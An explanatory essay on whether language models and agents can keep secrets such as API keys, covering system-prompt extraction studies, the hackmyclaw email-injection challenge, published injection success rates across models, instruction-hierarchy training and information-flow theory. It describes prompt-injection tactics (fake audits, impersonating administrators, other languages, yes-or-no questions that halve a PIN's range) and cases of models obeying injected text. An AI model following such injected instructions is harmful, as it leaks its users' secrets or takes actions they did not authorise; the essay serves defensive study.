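*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the more hopeful conclusion that defensive instructions are effective. Its attacks were fixed prompts, written by hand and designed to extract the exact text of the system prompt. Both studies could be right. An instruction may well stop a model from reciting its prompt in response to a familiar request but do little against an attacker who keeps changing approach and will accept a paraphrase.

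The study with hopeful results measured exact copying, which is more relevant to someone protecting a key. But its attackers didn't adapt to the defences, and the winning teams in the SaTML contest broke the harder defences by adapting their attacks.

### Replacing the prompt with a stand-in

Another approach is to let the attacker succeed but make what he extracts useless. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2025) replaces the system prompt with a stand-in that makes the model behave the same way.

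A language model converts each fragment of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. ProxyPrompt replaces the embeddings of the original prompt with others that need not correspond to any readable text. To find the replacements, the defender collects typical user questions and adjusts the numbers in small steps until the model's answers match those it gives with the original prompt. An attacker who then gets the model to recite its instructions should get text that neither reveals the original prompt nor works as a substitute for it.

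Zhuang and colleagues tested defences on 264 combinations of a model and a system prompt. ProxyPrompt protected 94.7% of them (all but 14), and the next-best defence protected 42.8% (all but 151).

Few developers can currently use it. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the defender needs the model's weights to calculate the adjustments and has to feed embeddings into the model directly, while customers of the big commercial APIs can send only text. Those customers could use it only if the providers offered it.

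A stand-in prompt also can't hide what the model does. The bank's chatbot in OWASP's example would still have to enforce its transfer limit, so customers could discover the limit by using the chatbot. ProxyPrompt protects the prompt's wording and any contents that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

A key can't be protected with a stand-in the way instructions can. A stand-in for instructions works because many different inputs can lead to roughly the same behaviour, which is good enough, but GitHub accepts only the exact token. If the model can still write the correct token into a request to GitHub, the stand-in must contain all the information in the token, and an attacker can try to make the model write the token somewhere else. If the model can no longer write the token, the request fails. If the model never has to write it, the developer can delete it from the prompt and let another program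 add it to the request.

### What follows for a key

JustAsk's headline result is almost no evidence of whether a model can keep keys secret, because it measures how similar the extracted text is in meaning to the whole system prompt. An attacker who extracted all of a long prompt except the API key in it would get a similarity close to 1 but no access to anything. The similarity would be low if he extracted only the key, even though he could then access everything it protects.

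Zheng and colleagues at first included API keys and tokens in their test prompts, but dropped them because they "proved impractical to extract" and rarely appear in real system prompts. This suggests that text resembling a credential is harder to extract from a model than its guidelines are. The evidence is weak, though, because the paper doesn't report how many attempts the researchers made, on which models, or whether any succeeded.

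A key should be easier to keep secret than instructions. The model's ordinary answers don't depend on the key, so nobody can work it out by watching how a chatbot behaves. The chatbot can also refuse to discuss the key without inconveniencing honest users, whereas refusing to discuss its role would annoy them. These advantages are smaller for an agent that has to write the key into its tool calls, because it has a legitimate reason to copy the key exactly, and an attacker only has to change where the copy goes.

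But a key needs much stronger protection, because a single leak is a complete loss. Of these experiments, only the SaTML contest properly tested a random string, and a 4% success rate per chat was enough for attackers to win half the time. Newer models may do far better, but the JustAsk figures can't show whether they do.

OWASP's guidance applies whether or not this question is settled. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its top 10 list on 3 August. Prompt injection is still the first risk on the list, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. SecureFlag, a security training company, explains that the entry on system prompts now covers all the hidden context an application supplies, including tool descriptions and retrieved documents. Designers should assume that outsiders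 can discover this material, and the older advice to keep credentials out of it still holds.

The 2025 edition gives more detail on what to do instead. OWASP advises developers to leave decisions about permissions to ordinary software that applies fixed rules and keeps a record. It also advises them to divide work that needs different levels of access among several agents, each with only the permissions its task requires. For the bank's chatbot, the payment system should enforce the $5,000 limit, so that a customer who reads the instruction still can't exceed it. Such a check can't make a leaked password harmless, so OWASP advises storing credentials in systems that the model can't directly access.

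## How well do the newest models guard a secret under attack?

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and access to a file of secrets, then invited readers of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, to get the secrets out by email. Much like the false Anna, entrants in the challenge, called hackmyclaw, could write to the assistant but couldn't watch it work. By late June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, and nobody had succeeded, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026).

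### Six thousand emails

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the setup and the first three days. The agent, named Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal assistants, and used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. About 15 lines of security rules put the file off limits, forbade Fiu to quote or paraphrase it, and listed things Fiu must never do because of an email, such as running commands, changing its own files or sending data to outside addresses.

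No other program enforced these rules. Writing on Hacker News as cuchoi (2026), Irarrázaval explained that Fiu could send email and that its instruction to get his approval first was only a line in the prompt. He left out stronger defences to test the model's baseline resistance.

In three days, 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails. Some announced an emergency or a compliance audit, and one claimed to come from Fiu's future self. Someone posed as an OpenClaw administrator. Several people tried French, Spanish or Italian, in which models may have had less safety training. Plain orders to ignore the instructions failed at once. Irarrázaval thought fake support tickets and appeals to authority came closer to working, though he doesn't explain how he judged this.

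The result is far better than in the SaTML contest, where 4% of chats led to a correct guess. But the models in that contest were much older, and attackers could practise and hold long conversations, whereas Fiu's attackers got a short reply or none. With an unlimited budget, Irarrázaval would have the agent answer every email, since each reply gives the attacker information. He considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. He also tested only one model, and expects smaller ones to do worse.

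The number of attacks probably helped the agent too. After a few hundred, Fiu began to skip emails that looked like earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. One commenter in cuchoi's thread expected the defence to win because Fiu would see many attempts each time it checked its mail, and the clumsy ones would make the subtle ones easier to spot. A single malicious email in an ordinary inbox would have no other attacks around it to help the agent recognise it.

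### What zero in 6,000 rules out

Suppose that every attempt had the same chance p of success and that the attempts were independent. The chance that all 6,000 would fail is then (1 − p)^6000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^6000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/6000 = 0.05%

The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the challenge's results are also consistent with a rate of 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 more attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9995^10,000). An attacker who can automate the emails could easily send that many.

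But neither assumption really holds. One entrant sent 20 variations in four minutes, and if the first failed, the other 19 probably had little chance. Fiu's memory of earlier attacks also affected how it treated later ones. If each of the 2,000 people counts as a single trial, the upper bound triples to 0.15% per person.

The attempts weren't alike either, because some attackers are much better than others. If one attacker in 1,000 knows a method that always works, a random group of 2,000 has about a 14% chance (0.999^2000) of including no such person, so the challenge could easily have ended as it did. Yet that attacker would need only one email. The upper bound also applies only to people like those who entered, not to a criminal group that spends months on one valuable target.

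Opus 4.6 did much worse in some other tests. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that 200 attempts in a coding environment all failed.

Email was not entirely safe either. Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* lists a 2% success rate against Opus 4.6, or one success in 50 attacks, and a 20% rate against GPT-5.3-Codex. The setup differed from Irarrázaval's, so the comparison is loose, but the 50 attacks exposed some kind of weakness, while 6,000 emails from volunteers did not.

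### Rates from the developers

Developers publish a *system card* with each major model, reporting the tests they ran before release. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared its own models with other companies' on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which worked in partnership with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. Contestants had searched for injections that would make an agent do irreversible harm in 28 scenarios. Anthropic used 1,130 of these injections that had worked well across different models.

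A single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded at least once 30.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. The rate for Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer, was 16.5%.

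These numbers are probably fair, although Anthropic came first in its own comparison. It tested its models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some. OpenAI's card later gave a worse figure for Sol than this comparison did, 27.0%, on a larger set of Gray Swan's attacks.

The harm in these scenarios includes destroyed data and unwanted payments as well as stolen data, so the figures don't measure how often models leak secrets. They also leave out leaks that happen without an injection, such as those caused by an ordinary but ambiguous request.

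Successful attacks also cluster. If each attempt against Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds would be about 38% (1 − 0.969^15), but the measured figure is only 20.0%. One simple explanation is that Sol is vulnerable in a few scenarios and resistant in the rest. If attacks worked 14.5% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the others, the average success rate would be 3.1% for one attempt and about 19% for 15.

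Anthropic's test of screen control shows this pattern more directly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5, about 15 of these attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the attacker succeeded about once in 13 attempts. If the successes had been spread at random, roughly nine scenarios would have had at least one.

The average is therefore a poor guide for an agent's owner. Hundreds of attempts may fail if the agent's work resembles one of the 13 scenarios that withstood attack, but a dozen or so may be enough if it resembles the other one. The owner has no easy way to tell which it is.

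The rates also depend heavily on how the agent reads the hostile text. This table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded in three of Anthropic's tests, with the models' extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Screen control | Web browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
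| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Mythos 5 came second only to Opus 5 in the Gray Swan comparison, where attacks on it succeeded 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts. In the browser test, nearly a third of single attempts succeeded. Anyone relying on the Gray Swan figure alone would have badly overestimated how safe it was to let this model browse without other protection.

Anthropic sells its browser product with added safeguards. *Probes* inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The strictest setting, called auto mode, also adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments. Without these safeguards, Mythos 5 resisted only about 70% of the attempts. By the same arithmetic as before, zero failures in 129 environments is compatible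 with a failure in up to 2.3% of similar ones.

### Newer models

OpenAI's next large model, Astra, did much better than Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time. The rate for Sol was 27.0% on the same set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. Astra was tested with safeguards enabled, which may explain some of the improvement. Its rate is still about four times the July figure for Opus 5, though the sets of attacks differ.

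Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Cheaper models have also improved. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

These are large gains in a short time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with ten attempts beat Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of late 2025, 33.6% of the time. The screen control tests show a similar trend. VentureBeat gives a figure of 78.6% for Opus 4.6, which presumably means that the attacker broke 11 of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts. Five months later, the corresponding figure for Opus 5 was one in 14. Anthropic may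 have changed the scenarios or the attacker, but only a big change would explain the difference.

### Teaching a model whom to obey

Most of this improvement probably comes from training. Developers rank the sources of instructions in an *instruction hierarchy*. The operator's system prompt comes first, the user's requests second, and tool results, such as emails and web pages, last. The model should treat tool results as information, not as orders.

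The model can use the role marked on each message to decide which instructions to follow. The developer trains it on conversations in which instructions from different levels conflict. For example, the system prompt might forbid it to reveal a key while an email asks for that key. The developer rewards outputs that follow the higher level, and training adjusts the model's weights to make such outputs more likely. The developer must also reward the model for finishing the job, because an assistant that ignored everything in Anna's email could not file her bug.

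OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red because people can't write enough attacks by hand. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for the attacks it found, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI then trains its models to withstand these attacks while still completing legitimate tasks.

Models trained against GPT-Red resist its attacks extremely well. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.99% of attacks in which a user tried to override the operator. It also withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for Sol. A model should do well against the attacker it trained with, but it is harder to know how well it would resist unfamiliar kinds of attack.

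OpenAI tested Astra on a related problem, jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get help that the model should refuse. In one test, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and Astra's refusal rates were high. Astra also did better than earlier models in longer conversations with attackers quite different from those used in training. OpenAI calls these results promising evidence that the resistance carries over to attackers not used in training.

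The evidence on injection is mixed. From Sol to Astra, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% against GPT-Red, a factor of 18, but only from 27.0% to 8.5% against Gray Swan's human-written attacks, a factor of three. Some of this gap comes from measurement, because the success rate within 15 attempts falls more slowly than the rate for one attempt when successes cluster. The improvement against unfamiliar attackers still looks real, but considerably smaller than the improvement against GPT-Red.

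Results for the three GPT-5.6 models show more clearly how much the choice of attacker matters. TechRepublic reports failure rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna against GPT-Red's indirect attacks. The order was reversed against Gray Swan's contestants, with Luna more than twice as easy to break as Sol.

In another of OpenAI's tests, posts on a simulated message board for AI agents encouraged the agent being tested to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, although it withstood 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Astra followed none of the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate, but the result shows that a model can resist injections in emails and web pages and still obey them in a less familiar place.

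The hierarchy also depends on knowing where a text came from, which leaves a gap that better training may not easily close. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 became more resistant to instructions in web pages and tools but less resistant to instructions in text that users paste in. If the user copies the false Anna's email into the chat, it arrives marked as the user's own message, and the model has to work out from the wording alone that a stranger wrote part of it. A model that trusts its user more may well be worse at detecting this.

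### A rate is not a bound

Attacks have become much harder. Two thousand people failed to get a secret out of a model that was protected by 15 lines of text and is no longer among the best. Developers have retired several older tests because their models scored almost perfectly on them. Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks. The attacker in these tests practises on the scenarios used for scoring and gets many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt.

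That argument is weaker for agents that anyone can install. An attacker can run a private copy, try thousands of emails on it without anyone noticing, and send the real target only the one that worked. Irarrázaval has published Fiu's configuration.

Each measured rate applies only to the attackers tested. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones. Gray Swan's contestants wrote their attacks before Opus 5 existed, so Opus 5's 2.0% is the rate for attacks designed to beat other models. Someone who worked on Opus 5 directly might succeed much more often. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had also practised on earlier models.

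A successful attack is also easy to repeat. Anthropic points out that a single payload on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, about 20 will follow the attacker's instructions. But an attacker has no reason to use an average attack, and nobody knows how often the best one succeeds.

Willison accepts that the training is working but still advises against any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated one would fail. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers it known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter on his blog replied that the paper Schneier relies on is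 about jailbreaks and doesn't prove this. The commenter found it plausible that today's models will always be somewhat confusable, but thought other architectures might not have this weakness.

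## What would a guarantee of secrecy say?

A guarantee of secrecy would have to cover attackers nobody has tested, which a success rate measured in a test does not. It would also have to define a leak precisely enough for someone to prove that none can happen. Researchers worked out such definitions for ordinary programs long before language models existed, and people who design agents now borrow them.

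### Labels and their order

Most computer systems use access control, which determines whether a program may open a file but not what it does with the contents afterwards. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a design for a safer command line for agents, explains why this isn't enough. Fetching a page from a public website is normally harmless, but it leaks confidential data if the agent puts that data in the address it requests. A list of approved websites can't distinguish the harmless requests from the leaks. *Information-flow control* can, because it tracks where the confidential data goes.

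The basic theory comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). Each piece of data has a *label*, and a rule determines which labels may flow to which. The simplest case has two labels, public and secret. Public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go into a public one.

To be consistent, the rule must allow a program to copy a to c if it may copy a to b and b to c, since the two permitted steps achieve the same thing. When a program computes a result from several inputs, Denning argues that the result's label must be the *join* of the inputs' labels, written ⊔. This is the least strict label that is at least as strict as each of them, so public ⊔ secret is secret. With a less strict label, a program could get around the rule by mixing secret data with public data. Under these assumptions, the labels form a lattice.

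Two levels are too few for most companies, so Costa and colleagues also use labels that list the people who may read the data. Suppose A, B and C may read a budget, and B, C and D may read a list of salaries. If an agent writes a summary of both, the label of the summary is

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A may not see the salaries and D may not see the budget, so only B and C may read the summary. The agent may email it to B, but the system must block a message addressed to both A and B.

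Joins can only make labels stricter. If the agent adds a line from a contract that only A and D may read, nobody may read the result.

### Copying and branching

*Taint tracking* is a common way to apply labels while a program runs. Whenever the program copies or combines data, the tracker labels the result with the join of the inputs' labels, and it checks the label before data leaves the system. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, gives the example of TaintDroid, a phone tool that can label the user's location as secret and detect when an app sends it to someone else.

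This works for an *explicit flow*, in which the program copies the secret:

```
message = pin
send(message)
```

The variable `message` inherits the label of `pin`, so the tracker blocks the second line. In an *implicit flow*, the program branches on the secret instead:

```
if pin >= 5000: send("high")
else: send("low")
```

The words "high" and "low" were already in the program and have no secret label, so a simple tracker lets them through, but the recipient learns which half of the range the PIN is in. An agent that fetches one web page for yes and another for no leaks information in the same way.

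A better tracker would also take the condition into account and label anything the program writes inside a branch on a secret as secret. That stops the two-line program, but it doesn't stop a slightly longer one that Denning credits to Fenton. This program copies a secret a, which is either true or false, into b:

```
b = false; c = false
if not a: c = true
if not c: b = true
```

If a is true, the program skips the assignment to c, so c stays false and public. The last line then sets b to true, and b stays public because the condition depended only on public data. If a is false, c becomes true and secret, so the program skips the assignment to b, which stays false and public. Either way, b ends up equal to a but labeled public, because the tracker can't label an assignment that never runs.

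Denning's remedy is to analyse the program before it runs and insert an instruction that marks c as secret whichever branch the program takes. This works only if someone can inspect the program's branches in advance. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language for agents with a different remedy. The system halts a program that tries to add to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret.

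Many trackers in everyday use ignore branches. Schoepe and colleagues consider this a key reason for the trackers' success, since following branches is hard in real programming languages.

### No visible difference

Instead of listing the ways a secret can leak, a definition can require that the secret make no visible difference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called this *noninterference*. They consider a system with several users, some of whom must not affect what an outsider sees. Let w be the sequence of all commands that users give, let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands of the restricted group, and let view(w) be what the outsider sees afterwards. The group does not interfere with the outsider if

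view(w) = view(purge(w)) for every w

In other words, the outsider would see the same thing if the group had done nothing. This condition is very strict. For example, if a file doesn't exist at the start, and the commands for creating and changing it don't interfere with the outsider, the system will always report to the outsider that the file doesn't exist, whatever the group has done.

For a program P with a secret input s and a public input x, the usual version is

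P(s₁, x) = P(s₂, x) for all s₁, s₂ and x

where P(s, x) stands for everything an observer can see. Inputs that differ only in the secret must give the same observable output. The branching program fails this test because it sends "low" for 1234 and "high" for 8765. Fenton's program also fails if the observer can see b.

The formula doesn't refer to attacks, which is its main advantage over a test. For the email assistant, x would include every email the false Anna could write, so a proof would cover injections nobody has invented yet.

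A proof of secrecy covers only the outputs that its definition of secrecy includes. Denning leaves out covert channels such as a program's effect on system load. Costa and colleagues leave out timing and the length of network packets. Someone who can measure these may learn a secret from a system even if its proof is correct.

### Chance and unfinished runs

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. The probabilistic form of noninterference therefore compares distributions. For every possible output o,

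Pr[P(s₁, x) = o] = Pr[P(s₂, x) = o]

A guarantee of secrecy has to cover how likely each output is, not only which outputs are possible. Suppose an assistant opens its emails with "Hello" 60% of the time if the PIN is at least 5000, and 50% of the time otherwise. One email reveals very little, but someone who reads a few hundred can tell quite reliably which half of the range the PIN is in.

Even systems that track labels carefully tend to fall short of this, because a tracker reveals something when it stops a run. A tracker that halts Fenton's program for trying to write to c inside the secret branch does so only when a is false, so a halt reveals that a is false. Denning noticed that a program could also cause violations on purpose, letting its owner work out the secret from the record of aborted operations.

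Most guarantees therefore don't cover whether a run finishes. For a program without randomness, they require two runs to give the same output if both finish and their inputs differ only in the secret. This property is called *termination-insensitive* noninterference.

Extending the weaker guarantee to programs that make random choices is harder than it looks. Garby and colleagues first defined it by comparing only the outputs of finished runs, but found that this definition was wrong. A small example suggests why. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and reports the result, except that it hangs if the coin lands heads and the secret is 1. The secret affects only whether the run finishes, which the weaker guarantee is supposed to allow. But heads accounts for half of the finished runs when the secret is 0 and none of them when it is 1, so the program would fail this comparison.

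Their final definition amounts to taking the larger of the two probabilities for each output and requiring that these add up to no more than 1. In the example, the larger probability is 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so the program passes. If a program always finishes, the definition is the same as requiring equal distributions.

Garby and colleagues prove a limit on how much a program can leak if it doesn't always finish. They measure the leak as half the sum of the differences in probability between the two distributions, and show that it can't exceed the average chance that a run fails to finish. The coin program never hangs for one secret and hangs half the time for the other, so its limit is 0.25, and it leaks exactly that much.

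Such a leak may be tolerable once but not repeatedly. If each run can reveal one bit by whether it stops, a loop that restarts the program with a new question each time can recover the whole secret. The weaker guarantee therefore offers little protection unless the tracker also covers the loop or something limits the number of restarts.

### What a simple tracker guarantees

Schoepe and colleagues defined *explicit secrecy* to describe what a tracker guarantees if it ignores branches. In a simple programming language, each complete or partial run of a program gives a list of the assignments and outputs it executed, without the conditions. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if every such list satisfies noninterference.

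The program that sends "high" or "low" satisfies explicit secrecy, although it violates noninterference. With the PIN 8765 it executes only `send("high")`, and that instruction sends the same word whatever the PIN is. The same applies to `send("low")`.

Explicit secrecy is usually the weaker requirement, but a few odd programs fail it and still satisfy noninterference:

```
if pin == 0: send(pin)
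else: send(0)
```

This program always sends 0, so it reveals nothing. But if the PIN is 0, it runs `send(pin)`, which on its own would reveal any PIN. Schoepe and colleagues therefore call the two properties incomparable.

Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy in their agent, because noninterference would forbid nearly every visible action once the agent might have read a secret. How much protection this gives up depends on the secret. An agent would need around 180 yes-or-no actions to reveal a token, and someone might notice, but a single action can reveal whether a patient has a particular disease.

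### Deliberate exceptions

Noninterference also rules out programs that people need. A cash machine has to respond differently to a right PIN and a wrong one. Ngo and Huisman (2013) point out in *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* that a password checker can't avoid leaking information, since even a wrong guess lets the attacker rule out one password.

The usual solution is *declassification*, a deliberate, permitted release of information derived from a secret. Schoepe and colleagues give the example of a website that logs the requests it receives, some of which contain passwords. Writing a whole request to the log, password included, violates explicit secrecy. If the program removes the password first and marks the rest as a permitted release, it satisfies the amended definition, which requires that an observer learn nothing from explicit flows except at the marked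 releases.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, summarises earlier research that sorts rules for such releases by what may be released, who may release it, where and when. At a cash machine, for example, the bank might allow its PIN-checking program to reveal whether a PIN is right, up to three times, before the machine keeps the card.

Marking a release as permitted doesn't make it small. Someone still has to work out how much it gives away.

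### How much a PIN checker leaks

Suppose a PIN has four random digits, so that 10,000 values are equally likely, and an attacker tries one of them. The leak is the attacker's uncertainty before the answer minus the uncertainty after it. The best-known measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, the average of log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each. If a program uses no randomness and the secret is its only unknown input, its leak equals the entropy of its output, as lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) show. The checker answers "right" once in 10,000 times, so it leaks

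(1/10,000) × log₂(10,000) + (9,999/10,000) × log₂(10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits

The PIN has about 13.3 bits of entropy, so this looks negligible.

Now suppose the attacker gets one final guess. Without the checker's answer, it would be right 1 time in 10,000. With the answer, there are two possibilities. The attacker may already have found the PIN, or may have to choose among the 9,999 that remain. The overall chance of a correct final guess is

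(1/10,000) × 1 + (9,999/10,000) × (1/9,999) = 2/10,000

So an answer that leaks 0.0015 bits by Shannon's measure doubles the attacker's chance. *Min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that chance grows. Here it is 1 bit, nearly 700 times the Shannon figure.

Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A program that reveals whether the PIN is at least 5000 also raises the chance of a correct final guess to 2 in 10,000, so its min-entropy leakage is again 1 bit. Its Shannon leakage is also 1 bit, far more than the checker's. The difference matters if the attacker can make more queries. Fourteen questions that each halve the range are always enough to find the PIN, whereas after fourteen tries at the checker, the chance of a correct final guess is only 15 in 10,000. Ngo and Huisman consider the halving program more dangerous, and it leaks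 more than the checker only by the Shannon measure.

In another of their comparisons, the Shannon measure ranks two programs in the wrong order. The secret is a random 64-bit number. The first program prints all of it if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. The Shannon leakage is 8.17 bits for the first and 9 bits for the second. But the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 2^55 possibilities. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) gives formulas for the min-entropy leakage of such programs, which come to about 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second.

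For a credential, min-entropy is probably the better measure, at least for a single leak. Part of a token is useless to a thief until the rest can be guessed, so average leakage can be low even when there is a small chance of losing the whole token. Ngo and Huisman conclude that no single measure is likely to suit every case. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) describes a later approach called g-leakage, in which the analyst also models what the attacker wants and can do.

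### Who influenced the release

The labels so far have been *confidentiality* labels, which record who may read data. *Integrity* labels record who may have influenced it. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that work on many requests over time, traces the confidentiality rules to a model by Bell and LaPadula and the integrity rules to one by Biba.

For integrity, the join of two lists of people is instead their union. If A, B and C could have written one document and B, C and D another, any of the four may have influenced a summary of both, so the summary's list is {A, B, C, D}. If there are only two levels, trusted and untrusted, anything that depends even partly on untrusted data is untrusted.

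An agent with a secret needs both kinds of label, because an attacker who can steer its actions can also choose which permitted disclosures it makes. Suppose a bank's assistant may answer yes-or-no questions about a customer's PIN. If the customer asks "Is it 4071?", the answer leaks very little. But a stranger who controls the questions through an email can ask whether the PIN is at least 5000 and keep halving the range. Fourteen answers, all allowed by the rule, are enough to reveal the PIN.

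Kim and colleagues state two rules for agents. The integrity rule permits an action only if the model's decision to take it, including the relevant details, depends entirely on trusted data. The confidentiality rule permits data to leave only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

If the email assistant follows only the confidentiality rule, the false Anna can't get the token, but she can still get the "payroll" repository deleted. If it follows only the integrity rule, her email can't cause the leak or the deletion. But the assistant could still publish the token by mistake, as Together AI's coding agent did with a credential, because that can happen without untrusted data. The integrity rule also severely limits useful work. Once an ordinary assistant has read the real Anna's email, its context is untrusted, so it can't file her bug report without an exception.

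For actions that send data, a designer can instead require that at least one of the rules hold. The assistant may then write to people on the list of readers even after reading a stranger's email. It may also send data to someone who isn't on the list, but only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. Researchers call this *robust declassification*. For example, the assistant can send a report to a new client if the user asks it to, but the system blocks the report if a stranger asks for this by email.

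This protection depends on correct integrity labels. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted by default, so if the user pastes in an email from the false Anna, the system will trust it and permit a release that she chose.

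## Why is such a guarantee hard to obtain for a learned model?

A tracker can follow a secret through an ordinary program because the program's text shows which values each line uses. A language model has no lines like `message = pin`. It runs the same calculations on every context, and any part of the context can affect any later part of the output.

Models process text in short fragments, often a word or part of one. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, *attention* layers carry information from earlier fragments to later ones. For each fragment, a standard attention layer takes a weighted average of information from all the fragments up to that point. It gives fragment i a score zᵢ and calculates its weight as

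aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

An exponential is always greater than zero, so every fragment gets some weight, including a password unrelated to the question. The model repeats this in dozens of layers, each working on the mixture from the previous one.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, studied how this affects tools that trace data through software. They collected prompts from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. In these prompts, a program fills the gaps in a template with values such as a question or a document. Between 12% and 14% of the values had no visible effect on the model's output, but they can't be identified by reading code. Existing tools therefore either ignore flows through the model, which can miss leaks, or avoid missing any by assuming that every input reaches the output.

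### How the labels spread

Suppose the email assistant runs under a tracker of the second kind, which labels everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context. The user's request to file Anna's bug contains nothing private.

The assistant opens Anna's email. Ben, who maintains her product, also reads the support address she sent it to, so the email's readers are {user, Anna, Ben}. Everything the model writes now has these three readers as its label. The assistant could still file the bug in a repository that only these three people can open.

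It doesn't know which repository to use, so it searches the mailbox for the product's name. One of the results is a message from Carla in human resources about Ben's salary, which only the user and Carla may read. The label becomes

{user, Anna, Ben} ∩ {user, Carla} = {user}

The model then writes a bug report that repeats Anna's description and contains nothing from Carla's message. The tracker cannot verify this, so it labels the report {user}, and the system blocks it because Anna and Ben can read the repository. Carla's message stays in the context, so for the rest of the task the assistant may write only to the user. The system would block even a one-line thank-you to Anna.

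Researchers call this *label creep*. An access token in the system prompt would cause it from the start, because only the user and GitHub may read the token.

By the standard of noninterference, the tracker may be right, because Carla's message probably changed the probabilities of some words in the bug report, if only slightly. For this reason, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, consider noninterference too strong a target for agents. Anyone who wants finer tracking therefore has to decide how much influence to tolerate and how to measure it.

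### Why testing can't settle it

Noninterference requires that, for every prompt, the output have the same distribution whatever the secret is, but a test compares only a few secrets on a few prompts, and even that can be hard.

Suppose the model begins its reply with "Hello" with probability 0.500 if it holds one secret and 0.501 if it holds another. In 1,000 runs, the expected number of hellos is 500 or 501, but chance typically moves the actual count by about 16. Someone who guessed the secret from the count would be right about 51% of the time. In a million runs, the expected number is 500,000 or 501,000, and chance typically moves the actual count by only about 500, so the guess would be right about 84% of the time. After four million runs, it would be right about 98% of the time.

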